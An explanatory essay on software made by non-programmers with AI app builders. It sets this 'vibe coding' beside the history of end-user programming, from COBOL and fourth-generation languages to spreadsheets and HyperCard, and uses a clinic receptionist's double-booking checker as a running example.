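# Software made by non-programmers with AI tools: who gains, and what earlier end-user programming shows

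## What does it mean for a non-programmer to create software?

End-user programming is programming that people do for their own work or hobbies rather than to supply software to others. Examples include a teacher building a spreadsheet to turn marks into grades and a photographer writing a script to apply one filter to a hundred pictures. In *End-User Development*, Burnett and Scaffidi say people need it because professional developers know too little about each job, and work too slowly, to meet all the needs that differ from job to job and can change by the month or even the day.

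Toolmakers have tried for decades to make this kind of programming easier. Fourth-generation languages, which businesses used from the 1970s to the 1990s, generated reports, forms and queries from short, English-like statements. Low-code and no-code tools let people assemble applications mainly from visual components and settings. Spreadsheets reached more people than either. In the 2020s, people also began describing programs in ordinary language and having a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write the code.

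### Purpose and skill

*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, a survey of the research by Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011), defines a program as any collection of specifications that can take varying inputs and that a computing device can execute. This includes Java code, but also a spreadsheet formula, a rule that sorts e-mail, and the settings that make a video recorder tape a show at eight o'clock. A formula that adds up a column is a program because it will also add up whatever next month's column holds, whereas adding up the column once on a calculator is only a calculation.

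Programming is "end-user" when the program is mainly for the programmer's own use. A developer with decades of experience who writes throwaway code to find a bug is doing end-user programming. So is an accountant who tracks a family loan in a spreadsheet at home, but the same accountant is doing something closer to professional work when the whole office relies on a shared tax spreadsheet. Ko and colleagues treat this as a continuum, since there is no sharp change between five users and fifty.

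"End-user programmer" and "non-programmer" are different categories, though they overlap a lot. A non-programmer cannot read or write code in a general-purpose language such as Python or Java. Many research scientists can, but they are still end-user programmers because they program only for their own ends. Many office workers fit both categories, since they can't read or write such code but have written spreadsheet formulas for years. People in both groups tend to have domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the problem that the program should solve, such as accounting rules or clinic procedures.

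Defining the activity by purpose is useful because purpose explains much of how people work. According to Ko and colleagues, professionals state their requirements explicitly, test cautiously and debug systematically. End-user programmers leave their requirements unstated, fix bugs as they run into them, and are "overconfident" about testing. Ko and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to priorities and only "perhaps" to inexperience, because end-user programmers write programs as a means to an end, and testing takes time away from their actual job. If that's right, an AI that supplies the missing skill won't by itself make anyone test more.

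### The steps of making a program

A receptionist with no programming training might want a tool that spots double bookings at a small clinic. The same few jobs need doing whoever builds it and whatever technology they use.

Someone has to decide what the software should do, including what counts as a double booking. The obvious case is two patients with the same doctor at the same time, but two doctors might also need the one room with the ultrasound machine, or a patient might book by phone and then again online. Some overlaps are deliberate, as when the nurse gives flu vaccinations to six people in a single ten-minute slot. End-user programmers have an advantage here because the requirements are their own, so nobody needs to interview them. But Ko and colleagues point out that such requirements can stay implicit, "perhaps not even consciously recognized", and often become clear only once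 building has begun.

The next job is to write a specification, a statement of what the program must do, including in unusual cases. Suppose appointment 1 runs from $s_1$ to $e_1$ and appointment 2 from $s_2$ to $e_2$. They overlap when each starts before the other ends:

$$s_1 < e_2 \quad \text{and} \quad s_2 < e_1$$

Two appointments clash if they overlap and share a doctor or a room. The overlap test uses $<$ rather than $\le$ because with $\le$, an appointment ending at 9:20 would clash with one starting at 9:20, and a fully booked day would show clashes from start to finish. The specification also has to cover cancelled appointments, vaccination sessions, and entries where somebody forgot to fill in the end time. The receptionist probably knows the right answer in each of these cases, but may never have had a reason to put it into words.

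The next step is the code itself, which reads the appointment list, compares the entries and displays the clashes. For most of the history of computing, the receptionist's project would have failed at this step. Ko and colleagues cite interviews with people who wanted to make web applications and could picture a simple one, but had no idea how to turn it into something that ran.

Testing means running the program on cases where the right answer is known, such as last week's list with two clashes deliberately added. Checking, which means finding out whether a program does what was wanted, also includes reading the code and proving things about it. The receptionist can test the program but can't read its code. A missed clash is also harder for her to notice than a false alarm, because the false alarm appears on her screen while the missed clash looks the same as a day with no clashes.

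The tool might run on one computer or on the web, and its list contains patients' names, so it matters who can open it. If the receptionist packages a version for colleagues, that release changes the activity by Ko and colleagues' definition, because the tool must now work for people with different habits and needs.

The last job is maintenance. The tool may need changing when the booking system's supplier renames a column, or when the clinic opens a second site that also has a Room 3. Professional developers spend more time testing and maintaining code than developing it, according to research that Ko and colleagues cite. The jobs don't come in a fixed order. For example, the receptionist may well discover the vaccination exception only when the finished tool flags it.

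### What an AI does with the request

Today the receptionist would most likely use an app builder, a service that turns a written description into a running application, usually without showing the code. *Software as Content* (2026) names Lovable, Bolt and Vercel's v0 as services that let non-developers produce an application, including its database and login system, from a single prompt. Clinics are among the intended customers. OpenAI's directory listing for Lovable includes a sample prompt for a small clinic's booking app with an availability calendar and confirmation e-mails. App builders rely on a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps. Programmers often use coding agents directly, with the code in view.

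Suppose the receptionist asks the agent for a page where she can upload the appointment list and see double bookings. The agent writes the code and shows a working preview. She uploads this week's list, sees the vaccination session marked in red, and says those overlaps are fine. The agent revises the rule, the preview updates, and everything looks right. But no two doctors happened to need the ultrasound room at the same time this week, so she never mentions rooms, and the tool doesn't check them.

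The services give her some help with this. *Build with Agent*, a guide from another app builder, Replit, advises users to ask for a plan first and check it for anything missing. It then advises them to use the preview as the intended user would and report exactly what they saw instead of writing "fix the form". If a change makes things worse, they can roll back to a saved checkpoint. Some of the checking is automatic. Lovable adds a small test whenever a user adds or changes a rule, such as a price, a limit or a date, and runs the relevant tests before reporting the work as done. According to Replit's *App Testing* page, its agent clicks through the app in a real browser and fixes the problems it finds.

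These tests are good at catching code that departs from the request. They help much less when the request left something out, because a test for a rule about doctors will pass even if the request should also have included a rule about rooms. The software will lack that rule unless a plan prompts the receptionist to think of it or the agent asks about it.

*Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025), a study of recorded programming sessions, describes someone building an exchange-rate application who asked for historical rates. The person had a range of dates in mind but didn't say so, and the model produced a picker for one date. That seemed good enough, so the session moved on. When the same person later asked explicitly for a date range in another part of the application, the new code still fetched only one day, probably because the model was following the earlier code. The sessions date from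 early 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are far more capable, so the second failure is presumably rarer now. But one date was a reasonable reading of the original request, so the first failure wasn't really one of capability. None of the sessions analysed featured someone without programming expertise.

### Vibe coding

This way of working is usually called "vibe coding", a term from a post on X by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on 2 February 2025. He described it as a new kind of coding in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the AI proposed without reading it and pasted error messages back in without comment. When a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". The term spread fast, and the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) records that Collins English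 Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025.

Karpathy was describing an expert who had chosen to stop reading code for a while. He could have gone back to reading it at any moment, which a non-programmer can't do.

People disagreed about what counts as vibe coding. Within weeks, the programmer Simon Willison objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025) that the term was being applied to all AI-assisted programming. He argued that if you have reviewed the AI's code, tested it thoroughly and can explain how it works, you are developing software, not vibe coding. Fowler's *Vibe Coding* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the kind Willison describes as software development "agentic programming", but acknowledges that many people now use "vibe coding" for both. Sarkar and Drosos chose not to make this distinction and counted any session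 that the programmer called vibe coding.

The research literature mostly follows the loose usage. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* and left the amount of code review out of their minimum definition because the sources differ on it. Of the 239 sources that contributed to the definition, 69% framed vibe coding as turning natural language into code, and only 14% as development by end users or non-programmers. Findings about "vibe coders" may therefore come from studies of professionals, so it helps to check who the subjects were.

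Even Willison's own distinction has become harder to maintain. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he admits that he no longer reads every line that agents write for him, even in software for production use. Professionals now review code to varying degrees, but non-programmers still fit the narrow definition of vibe coding exactly: they make software by prompting an AI and judge the result by how it runs, without reading the code.

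Willison and Fowler both think this is fine for a tool that only its maker uses, because the bugs affect only the maker. The receptionist's tool is a harder case because, although she may be its only user, a patient has to wait if it misses a clash.

### How many people were already doing this

Very large numbers of people who weren't employed as programmers were making programs long before LLMs. Researchers usually quote a figure of 55 million for the United States, which comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1995 prediction of the number of "performers" of end-user programming by 2005. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* found that the method behind this figure estimated how many people used computers in businesses, whether or not they programmed.

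In *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) used official labour statistics to project that American workplaces would have 90 million computer users by 2012. Over 55 million of them would use spreadsheets or databases, and over 13 million would describe themselves as programmers. The government projected under 3 million professional programmers.

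Neither figure of 55 million is a count of programmers. The second is an upper bound, because it includes everyone who uses a spreadsheet or database at work. Many of those people only look things up or type in names and numbers, which isn't programming because they write no formulas or queries for the machine to execute.

Such estimates draw on survey data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Most common uses for computers at work* (2005) counted 77 million US workers who used a computer on the job in October 2003. About 49 million of them (64.2%) used spreadsheets or databases, and about 13 million (16.4%) said they did programming. The true number of end-user programmers presumably lay between those two figures. The lower one includes professionals, but it leaves out people who write formulas and would never call it programming. Both figures cover only paid work, so hobbyists and schoolchildren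 would add to the total.

Even the low estimate of the number of end-user programmers is several times the number of professional programmers. People who build software with AI therefore have to be compared with this large existing group, and some of them will already have been making spreadsheets.

### Three claims in one word

Enthusiasts who say that AI "democratises" software are making at least three claims at once: that more people can make software, that what they make works, and that they are better off for having made it.

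*You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides democratisation into access, the ability to produce code, and control, the ability to inspect, evaluate, maintain and govern it. It argues that democratisation is an "illusion" because AI broadens access while control may become concentrated among those who understand the code or own the infrastructure. The evidence is one panel discussion among experts at Oregon State University, so this is an argument more than a finding, and "illusion" seems too strong. Spreadsheets have done their users a great deal of good, even though those users have never controlled the company that makes the program. But AI tools do bring a new loss of control, because the receptionist can't read what the app builder wrote for her, while people who wrote spreadsheet formulas could at least read them.

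In her case, some of the three claims can be true without the others. She has a tool, which is enough for the first. Whether it works depends on the clashes it misses, which can't be measured by counting applications built or users signed up. Even if it works perfectly, she might not benefit, because the clinic's booking system may already have had a clash warning that nobody had switched on. A tool that never checks rooms could still be a clear gain for a clinic that used to discover double bookings only when both patients were in the waiting room.

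## Why did English-like business languages and program generators not replace programmers?

Work on COBOL, the Common Business-Oriented Language, began in 1959. Its designers, who came from computer manufacturers and from the companies and government departments that bought large machines, wanted business programs to read like English. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, quote an early description of COBOL as "an English language programming system designed for non-professional programmers". Fourth-generation languages (4GLs) came with a similar promise around 1980. Both were successful products, and organisations still run a great deal of software written with them, but they did not remove the need for programmers.

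### COBOL

These lines, invented for illustration, put an order on hold when a customer owes too much:

```
IF BALANCE IS GREATER THAN CREDIT-LIMIT
    MOVE "HOLD" TO ORDER-STATUS
    PERFORM PRINT-WARNING.
```

According to Shneiderman, in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985), COBOL's designers apparently believed that English-like statements would let managers and other non-programmers read programs. He objects that "the semantics of programming are at least as challenging as the syntax". In other words, learning what statements make the computer do is at least as hard as learning how to write them.

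In early COBOL, for example, a full stop marked the end of an IF statement. If a programmer types an extra one after ORDER-STATUS, the condition covers only the first action, and the program prints a warning for every customer, including those who owe nothing, even though the indentation suggests that the warning is conditional. The compiler, which translates COBOL into machine instructions, accepts both versions. Shneiderman says that programmers often missed the full stop, so a manager would presumably do no better.

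The manager can understand every one of these lines and still not know what they do together, because that also depends on other parts of the program. COBOL keeps its descriptions of data in a separate part, which might define BALANCE as `PIC 9(5)`, a whole number of five digits. If another statement moves 100,000 into BALANCE, only the last five digits fit, so the program stores zero and a customer who owes 100,000 passes the credit check. PRINT-WARNING is the name of a block of instructions somewhere else, which the manager has to find. In early COBOL any part of a program could change any variable, so that block might set ORDER-STATUS back to its old value.

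Most people who programmed in COBOL were professional programmers, and their numbers kept growing. *Letting the computer boys take over*, a history of the occupation, records that there were no computer programmers in 1945. By 1967 industry observers counted at least 100,000 in the United States and warned that more were needed immediately. COBOL was only one cause of this growth, but Shneiderman lists a large community of data processing programmers among its achievements.

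COBOL and similar languages made it easier to become a programmer. Roger Clarke, an information systems consultant, writes that programmers in the 1970s produced about as many lines a day in these languages as they had in assembly language, which spells out individual machine instructions. Each line did more, so programmers got more done, and they needed less skill. But the people this helped still became programmers, and managers mostly kept asking them for programs.

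### Fourth-generation languages

By 1980 there weren't enough of those programmers. Users waited months or years for a system, according to *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), an issue of the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer. The Butler Cox Foundation (1985), a research service run by a London consultancy, reported that many users also had needs they never put forward, because they didn't believe the computing department could meet them.

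The best-known forecast came from the computing author James Martin in *Application development without programmers* (1982, though some references give 1981). In the preface, which Willison quotes, Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking fast, so most future computers would "have to work at least in part without programmers". This forecast is milder than the book's title, because "at least in part" could still leave much of the work to programmers.

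Martin put his hopes in non-procedural languages, in which the user states the result and the system supplies the steps. In FOCUS, a 4GL of the period, a request for sales totals looked roughly like this:

```
TABLE FILE SALES
SUM AMOUNT
BY REGION BY PRODUCT
IF YEAR EQ 1981
END
```

A COBOL program for the same report has to open the file, read one record at a time, skip the other years and sort the rest. It then has to keep a running total, detect when the region or product changes, print the total and reset it, and start a new page with headings when the current one is full. FOCUS could generate all of this because most business reports combine the same few operations.

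In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software is hard to build, Brooks (1986) lists the conditions under which program generators work well: a few parameters are enough to describe the problem, many methods of solving it are known, and there are explicit rules for choosing among them. His examples were sorting programs and some systems for solving differential equations, and he thought such neat cases were the exception in ordinary software. Programs that produce reports come fairly close to meeting his conditions.

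Many business rules can't be expressed as a request built from SUM and BY. Suppose an accounts clerk wants to apply each payment to the customer's oldest unpaid invoice, carry any remainder over to the next one, and skip invoices that are in dispute. Each step depends on what the last one left over, so somebody has to write out the steps in order, which is ordinary programming, whether in COBOL or in the procedural part of a 4GL.

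Jones (1989), in *Making Effective Use of Modern Development Tools*, a report for Butler Cox's clients, distinguishes fourth-generation languages (4GLs) for end users from those for professionals. End-user 4GLs, such as ICL's Query Master, usually offered only access to data and simple reports. Professional 4GLs, such as Powerhouse, could build a complete application but were more complex to use. Most 4GLs still required the developer to specify the order of operations. Application generators let developers lay out screens and menus visually instead of writing statements, though some also included a coding language. A few products, including FOCUS, served both professionals and end users.

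Most of the successes that *EDP Analyzer* reported involved simpler systems. At the American Society of Corporate Secretaries, which had a staff of 13, one administrator set up the membership files himself, and neither of the main files needed complex logic. At the publisher Scholastic, a vice president used a 4GL called NOMAD to build a system for analysing sales calls in under a week. He thought conventional programming would probably have taken months. He said you can expect such speed when the data is fixed, the logic is straightforward and you have a good idea of the reports you want. However, he was not a typical marketing executive, because he had previously run the company's data processing.

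### Who used the tools

Dart Industries, the third company in *EDP Analyzer*, gave three employees extensive training in FOCUS. They connected it to the company's financial database, wrote twenty standard reports and taught a course that took three mornings and an afternoon. They chose people with computer experience first, and had trained about 25 users by the time of the article. When the head office of the newly merged company needed a set of financial statements, a programmer and a financial manager together built the procedure to produce them in less than a week.

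Many firms called this kind of support group an information centre. It taught employees the tools and helped them when they got stuck. A Butler Cox report by Chang and colleagues (1982) gave companies guidelines for setting up a similar service. For *A Field Study of End User Computing*, Benson (1983) interviewed 67 end users and 19 computing professionals at twenty locations in St Louis, and found that end-user computing was in its early stages but apparently about to grow fast.

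The most detailed figures on who did the programming come from Rockart and Flannery (1981), in *The Management of End User Computing*. They interviewed about thirty users at one multi-billion-dollar company, which they called APEX, as part of a study of seven companies. More than 3,000 people at APEX used its shared computer system, and that use had grown by almost 25% a year while the data processing budget as a whole grew by 10%. Rockart and Flannery drew on data from several sites to estimate how these "end users" divided:

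| Group | Share of users | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated end users | 70–80% | None; they run systems that others built |
| Sophisticated end users | about 10% | They write programs for their own needs |
| Local support people in each department | 5–10% | They write programs for colleagues |
| Professional support staff | under 5% | They build and maintain systems for users |

So only about one user in ten was an end-user programmer in the strict sense. A manager at APEX recalled that people wrote their own programs when the language first arrived, but that small groups of programmers then formed in each department and everyone else gradually stopped. The members of these groups were officially financial analysts or market researchers, but several estimated that they spent over 80% of their time writing code. Users liked them because they were quick. One of these programmers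 estimated that the official computing department took eight months or more just to begin development. A good deal of programming had moved from the computing department to this new set of specialists.

APEX is an imperfect test of readable syntax, because its users mainly worked in APL, a terse language of special mathematical symbols. An English-like 4GL might have kept more of them writing their own programs. But Dart used such a language, and it too began with people who knew computers and supplied ready-made reports. *Rockart's Six Types of End Users*, a teaching slide on a later version of the classification, includes data processing programmers who work in end-user languages.

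### What the professionals gained

By the end of the 1980s, programmers had become major users of the tools that Martin had expected to reduce the need for programmers. The firms in Butler Cox's productivity programme told Jones that 4GLs and application generators would account for 45% of their application development and maintenance by the end of 1989. *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (Woodward, 1989) reported that COBOL was still their dominant language that December.

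Jones compared their projects with this formula:

$$\text{productivity} = \frac{\text{size}}{(\text{effort}/B)^{1/3} \times \text{time}^{4/3}}$$

Here size is the number of program statements the team wrote, and $B$ corrects for the project's scale. Jones reported the result as an index, which averaged 15.4 for projects written mostly in older languages and 14.6, slightly worse, for those built mostly with the newer tools.

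Counting statements understates the productivity of a concise language, though. If a programmer writes the same report in a 4GL with a third as many statements, and it takes just as long, measured productivity falls by two-thirds. Jones therefore adjusted for the average number of statements that each type of tool needs for a given amount of function, and the score for the newer tools rose to 19.4. He called this measure "hypothetical", and it depends heavily on those averages. Even on the adjusted measure, only 20% of the firms consistently did much better than before. He blamed the others for adopting the tools without changing how they worked or matching each tool to the right application.

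Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built the same application in COBOL and in two fourth-generation languages, dBase III and PC/Focus (the personal-computer version of FOCUS). Both fourth-generation versions were shorter, but the COBOL version performed clearly better. The COBOL version took longer to write than the dBase III version but less time than the PC/Focus version.

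Critics disputed the comparison. In *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, Mresse (1988) questioned the experimental set-up, and Misra and Jalics replied that they had never suggested 4GLs were unnecessary. In *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, Sheidler (1988), who worked for the company behind FOCUS, presented a 31-line version of an application that Misra and Jalics had said required a roundabout solution. If he was right, PC/Focus was better than their result implied. But two academics studying the tool had missed the short solution, and an accounts clerk probably would have too.

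These tools did not replace programmers, but they were still useful. COBOL programs could move between different makers' machines, and Shneiderman credits the language with greatly expanding the use of computers in business. Ivan Turkovic, a software developer who wrote about this history in January 2026, says billions of lines of COBOL still run, though he gives no source for the figure. Many business products still include report writers. SQL, a query language that began at IBM in the 1970s, is still the usual way to get information out of a database, and both programmers and business analysts write it.

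### Dijkstra's defence of formal notation

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that making programs resemble English was a mistake. His 1960s letter *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC* discusses a system that accepted mathematical notation and plain English. Its designer, H. J. Gawlik, wanted somebody who understood the problem but knew nothing of programming to be able to check a program. Dijkstra agreed that such a person could check it but doubted they would find the errors, because conversation trains people to work out what the other person means and overlook the nonsense. A reader who recognises the problem in familiar words will therefore probably be satisfied.

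Dijkstra (1979) went further in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (EWD 667), arguing that formal notation is more of a help than a hindrance. People who want to program in their native language assume the notation is the source of their difficulty. But a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a lot of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. High-level programming languages had been an improvement partly because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. He also argued that giving the machine more of the work would not necessarily leave less for the user, because communicating with the machine is itself work, and a badly chosen interface can create more work for both.

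His main evidence was the history of mathematics. He wrote that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress resumed once Viète, Descartes and others had developed symbols, which now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. In his view, the "naturalness" of ordinary language is mostly the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

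COBOL and the 4GLs test only part of this argument, because they are formal languages that happen to use English words. They bear out the earlier letter rather well. Someone who wants a list of the customers in Leeds and York might write this in SQL:

```
SELECT NAME FROM CUSTOMERS
WHERE CITY = 'LEEDS' AND CITY = 'YORK'
```

A SQL query that uses AND to list customers in two cities returns an empty list, because SQL applies the condition to one customer at a time and no customer's record has two values for the same city field. The correct word is OR, even though an English speaker would say "and". Dijkstra had warned about this kind of misleading resemblance to English.

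The same query is a problem for the 1979 note's argument, however, because the formal rules allow it even though it is nonsense. The database would reject a misspelled column name, but it accepts this query without an error message. Formal rules can catch statements that break them, but not a legal query for the wrong thing. They also wouldn't have helped the clinic receptionist notice that double bookings can involve rooms as well as doctors.

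Dijkstra also counted the benefits of notation for people who had already learned it. Schoolchildren can do algebra after years of lessons, but most office workers won't study that long to get one report. When the task was narrow enough, as at the Society of Corporate Secretaries, a few English-like commands worked well for a non-programmer. Dijkstra's argument explains well why English words don't make a program easy to check, but it doesn't show that every easier notation is a mistake. It may or may not apply to large language models, which accept requests that no COBOL compiler would.

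### Brooks's essence and accident

Brooks believed that the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". He divided the work into essence, which is working out the program's interlocking data, rules and functions, and accident, which is expressing them in a programming language and getting them to run on a machine.

His argument rests on simple arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share $a$ of the total effort, then a tool that reduces it to nothing makes the whole job faster by a factor of

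$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Eliminating accidental work, meaning work that the problem itself does not require, can yield a tenfold gain only if it takes up at least nine-tenths of programmers' effort. Brooks doubted that it still did. He credited high-level languages such as COBOL with at least a fivefold gain, which by the same arithmetic means that at least four-fifths of the effort before them was accidental. COBOL's successors would then have had less to offer because much of the accidental work had already gone.

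The evidence on 4GLs fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. One bank in Jones's report estimated that the main build phase of a system would take 210 person-days with its existing tool, and finished it in 150 with an application generator. That is a speed-up of 1.4, and only against the bank's own estimate. Modest gains could also mean that the tools were poor or that firms used them badly, as Jones thought. Neither Brooks nor the studies of 4GLs measured how much of the work was essential.

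Essence and accident are also hard to separate in practice. Scholastic's sales manager didn't know at first which reports he wanted. He found out by sitting at a terminal, asking for changes and seeing the revised reports straight away, so a quicker way of "saying it" helped him decide what to say. Brooks himself recommended rapid prototyping because he thought clients couldn't fully specify a modern software product until they had tried some versions of it.

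Brooks was writing about the productivity of people who could already program, which is a more serious limitation when the question is who gets to make software. If notation takes up a tenth of a professional's time, removing it saves only that tenth, but it could also let someone who can't use the notation make a program. A tool can therefore do little for programmers' productivity and still let many more people make simple programs.

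Brooks thought the most powerful productivity strategy for many organisations was to give personal computers and good general-purpose software to employees who knew nothing about computing, and "turn them loose". He wrote that people by then routinely used spreadsheets and simple databases for many jobs that would once have needed a custom COBOL program.

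## Why did the spreadsheet reach so many more people than HyperCard, visual programming and low-code?

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, came out in 1979, less than ten years before Brooks recommended giving employees general-purpose software. Nardi and Miller (1990), in *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development*, reported that people had bought about five million spreadsheet programs since 1986, more than any other kind of software except text editors. They considered the spreadsheet the only end-user programming tool in wide use.

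Apple's HyperCard had an early advantage over the spreadsheet because it came free with new Macintosh computers from 1987, while most people had to buy a spreadsheet. But few of its users built things with it. In January 1993 Apple counted three million active users and a little over 100,000 active developers, or about one developer for every thirty users, according to a press release that Fry posted to an online discussion group (*Apple takes back HyperCard*, 1993). The count covers "corporate, education and commercial" developers, so it may leave out people who made things at home. Even if the true number was three times as high, about nine users in ten only ran what others had built.

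### How a spreadsheet works

VisiCalc's grid copied the columnar paper that accountants used, with numbered rows and lettered columns. Each cell holds a label, a number or a formula that refers to other cells. Suppose a teacher wants to know what to charge for a museum trip. The labels go in column A and the working goes in five cells of column B:

| Cell | Label | The teacher types | The cell shows | With 30 pupils |
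|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Pupils | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| B2 | Ticket price | 12.50 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| B3 | All tickets | =B1*B2 | 300.00 | 375.00 |
| B4 | Coach hire | 180 | 180.00 | 180.00 |
| B5 | Charge per pupil | =(B3+B4)/B1 | 20.00 | 18.50 |

When six more pupils sign up, the teacher types 30 over the 24, and B3 and B5 change at once. The charge falls because more pupils share the coach. In algebra, with $n$ pupils, it is

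$$12.50 + \frac{180}{n}$$

but the teacher can find this out by trying a few numbers.

B5 depends on B3, so the spreadsheet has to calculate B3 first. The teacher never specifies that order. VisiCalc worked through the grid by rows or by columns, so a formula that referred to a cell further along could show an old value until the next recalculation. Later spreadsheets, such as Lotus 1-2-3, worked out the order from the references.

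For a second trip, the teacher can enter new figures in column C and copy the two formulas across. The copy of B3 becomes =C1*C2, because the reference to B1 means "two cells up". A programmer would write a loop or a function to get the same effect. If both trips should use the ticket price in B2, the copied formula must still point there, and the teacher has to learn to write `$B$2`, but not until there is a second trip.

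In *The spreadsheet interface* (1990), Nardi and Miller argue that a beginner needs only two ideas, that a cell is a variable and that a formula relates variables to each other. Built-in functions handle the steps a programmer would otherwise write out. SUM(C1:C8) adds up eight cells, whereas a conventional language of the time required a loop, a counter and a variable for the running total. An "if" in a spreadsheet is also easier to follow than one in a conventional program, because it affects only its own cell.

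*End-user Programming*, an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, emphasises that a spreadsheet has no separate step for running the program. The user presses Enter and sees the result. Professional programmers usually had to save, build and run their code to see what a change did.

### What spreadsheet users said

Nardi and Miller interviewed eleven spreadsheet users in their homes and offices and looked at their spreadsheets with them. Most of the users were non-programmers who had used spreadsheets for three to five years, and most of them usually used fewer than ten functions. When the interviewers asked about disadvantages, nobody complained about the formula language.

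One spreadsheet user, an accountant whom the researchers call Jennifer, could write conditions inside conditions and link several spreadsheets together. After five years she still hadn't learned to repeat an operation over a range of cells. Not knowing how to repeat operations would have stopped her from writing most useful programs in a conventional language, but she managed well with a spreadsheet and planned to learn how eventually.

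Jeremy, a finance executive, had programmers available to build his business plans but preferred to do it himself. He discovered which variables mattered as he built, and several times thought he had finished before noticing something he had left out. He would have struggled to give a programmer a specification because he didn't have one yet. With the spreadsheet's grid, he could start by putting related things in the same row or column.

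Nardi and Miller concluded that the spreadsheet's biggest advantage was motivational, because after a few hours people had a simple working program for a problem they already cared about. In their view, non-programmers are accountants or biologists whose work happens to involve calculation, rather than programmers who lack skill, and many have no interest in computers.

Nardi and Miller's study explains well why spreadsheets suited the people who kept using them, but it can't show how many gave up, because they looked for active users and found them through referrals. Even if users didn't complain, their formulas may still have been wrong, since people often miss mistakes in their own spreadsheets.

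### HyperCard

A HyperCard file, or "stack", is a set of cards that can hold text, pictures and buttons. HyperCard began as an address book. Espinosa recalls in *The Importance Of Hypercard* that his Apple colleague Bill Atkinson showed him the address book in early 1986, then added pictures and buttons that took the user from card to card. Later, users could write scripts for the buttons in a language called HyperTalk.

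HyperCard let people start with what they wanted to see on the screen. In *Decades After HyperCard, AI Is Democratizing Development Again*, a writer for TidBITS, a newsletter about Apple products, recalls that he tried BASIC and Pascal as a student and decided he wasn't cut out to be a programmer. With HyperCard, he could lay out buttons and fields first and add behaviour later, and he used it to publish the newsletter's early issues.

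The difficulty rose sharply when somebody needed a calculation. To build the museum trip in HyperCard, the teacher could draw five fields and a button, and give the button this script:

```
on mouseUp
  put field "Pupils" * field "Price" into field "Total"
  put (field "Total" + field "Coach") / field "Pupils" into field "Charge"
end mouseUp
```

The script is fairly easy to read, but to write it the teacher has to name the fields, know that HyperCard sends a "mouseUp" message when somebody clicks, and put the two calculations in the right order. If the teacher swaps them, the script calculates the charge from the previous total, and the charge is right only after a second click. If somebody changes the number of pupils but forgets to click the button, the card still shows the old charge. Another script could prevent that, but the teacher would need to know about another kind of message.

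Nardi made a similar criticism in her 1993 book *A Small Matter of Programming*. She thought HyperTalk had a friendlier syntax than C++ but was almost as complex as a conventional language. Anyone who wanted to build more than a simple prototype had to learn it, along with some basic computer science. Her research on spreadsheets had led her to favour small languages whose operations match a particular kind of work.

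People who did learn HyperTalk could build substantial systems. HyperActive Software's collection of users' stories includes one from Lars-Olof Albertson, who in 1988 built a system for evaluating foreign diplomas at a Swedish education agency. He meant it as a two-year prototype, but thirteen people were still working with it about ten years later. The popular game Myst also used HyperCard. So the amount people had to learn limited HyperCard's reach more than its capabilities did.

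Even a capable user could make design mistakes. The TidBITS writer made one that caused his searchable archive to grow too much with each issue. After 99 issues it was over 10 megabytes, at a time when hard drives held 40 to 160, and adding an issue had become intolerably slow. This helped persuade him to switch to plain text.

### Why HyperCard declined

Many of HyperCard's admirers blame Apple for its limited reach. Apple (1990) announced in September that its subsidiary Claris would take over HyperCard and sell the complete authoring system, while Macs would continue to come with a version that ran stacks, as HyperCard programs were called. TidBITS's *HyperCard Confusion* (1990) found that the program was the same in every package. By default, the free copy let people type in stacks but not build them, though they could change this setting. It came with a 35-page manual, while a guide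 of about 600 pages to HyperTalk, HyperCard's programming language, came with a $49 upgrade. A development kit with more manuals for beginners would cost $199.

Apple went further in September 1992 and began shipping new Macs with HyperCard Player instead of the fuller program, TidBITS reported. The Player could run stacks but not create them, so a user could no longer open somebody else's stack, see how it worked and change it.

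Claris had reasons to charge for HyperCard. Marriott, who worked there at the time, recalled in *Why did HyperCard wither away?* (2005) that the company offered free, unlimited technical support and that its staff would write scripts for callers. HyperCard became one of its most expensive products to support and made no profit. It also overlapped with FileMaker, the database program that earned Claris most of its money, and key members of the original HyperCard team had refused to move from Apple to Claris.

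Apple took development back in 1993, but the product never recovered. TidBITS's *Alas, HyperCard!* (1998) reports that Apple had moved the whole team to its video software, QuickTime, by autumn 1998. Apple stopped selling HyperCard in March 2004, according to Museums Victoria, an Australian museum body that holds a copy.

These decisions clearly damaged HyperCard, but it is much less clear that better ones would have given it the spreadsheet's reach. Apple published its count of users and developers only four months after the Player appeared, so most of the three million had presumably received a version that let them build, yet most weren't building. Other companies sold similar tools, such as SuperCard, but none became a major product. TidBITS attributes this to their not coming with every Mac. That must have hurt them, but spreadsheets had spread without that advantage.

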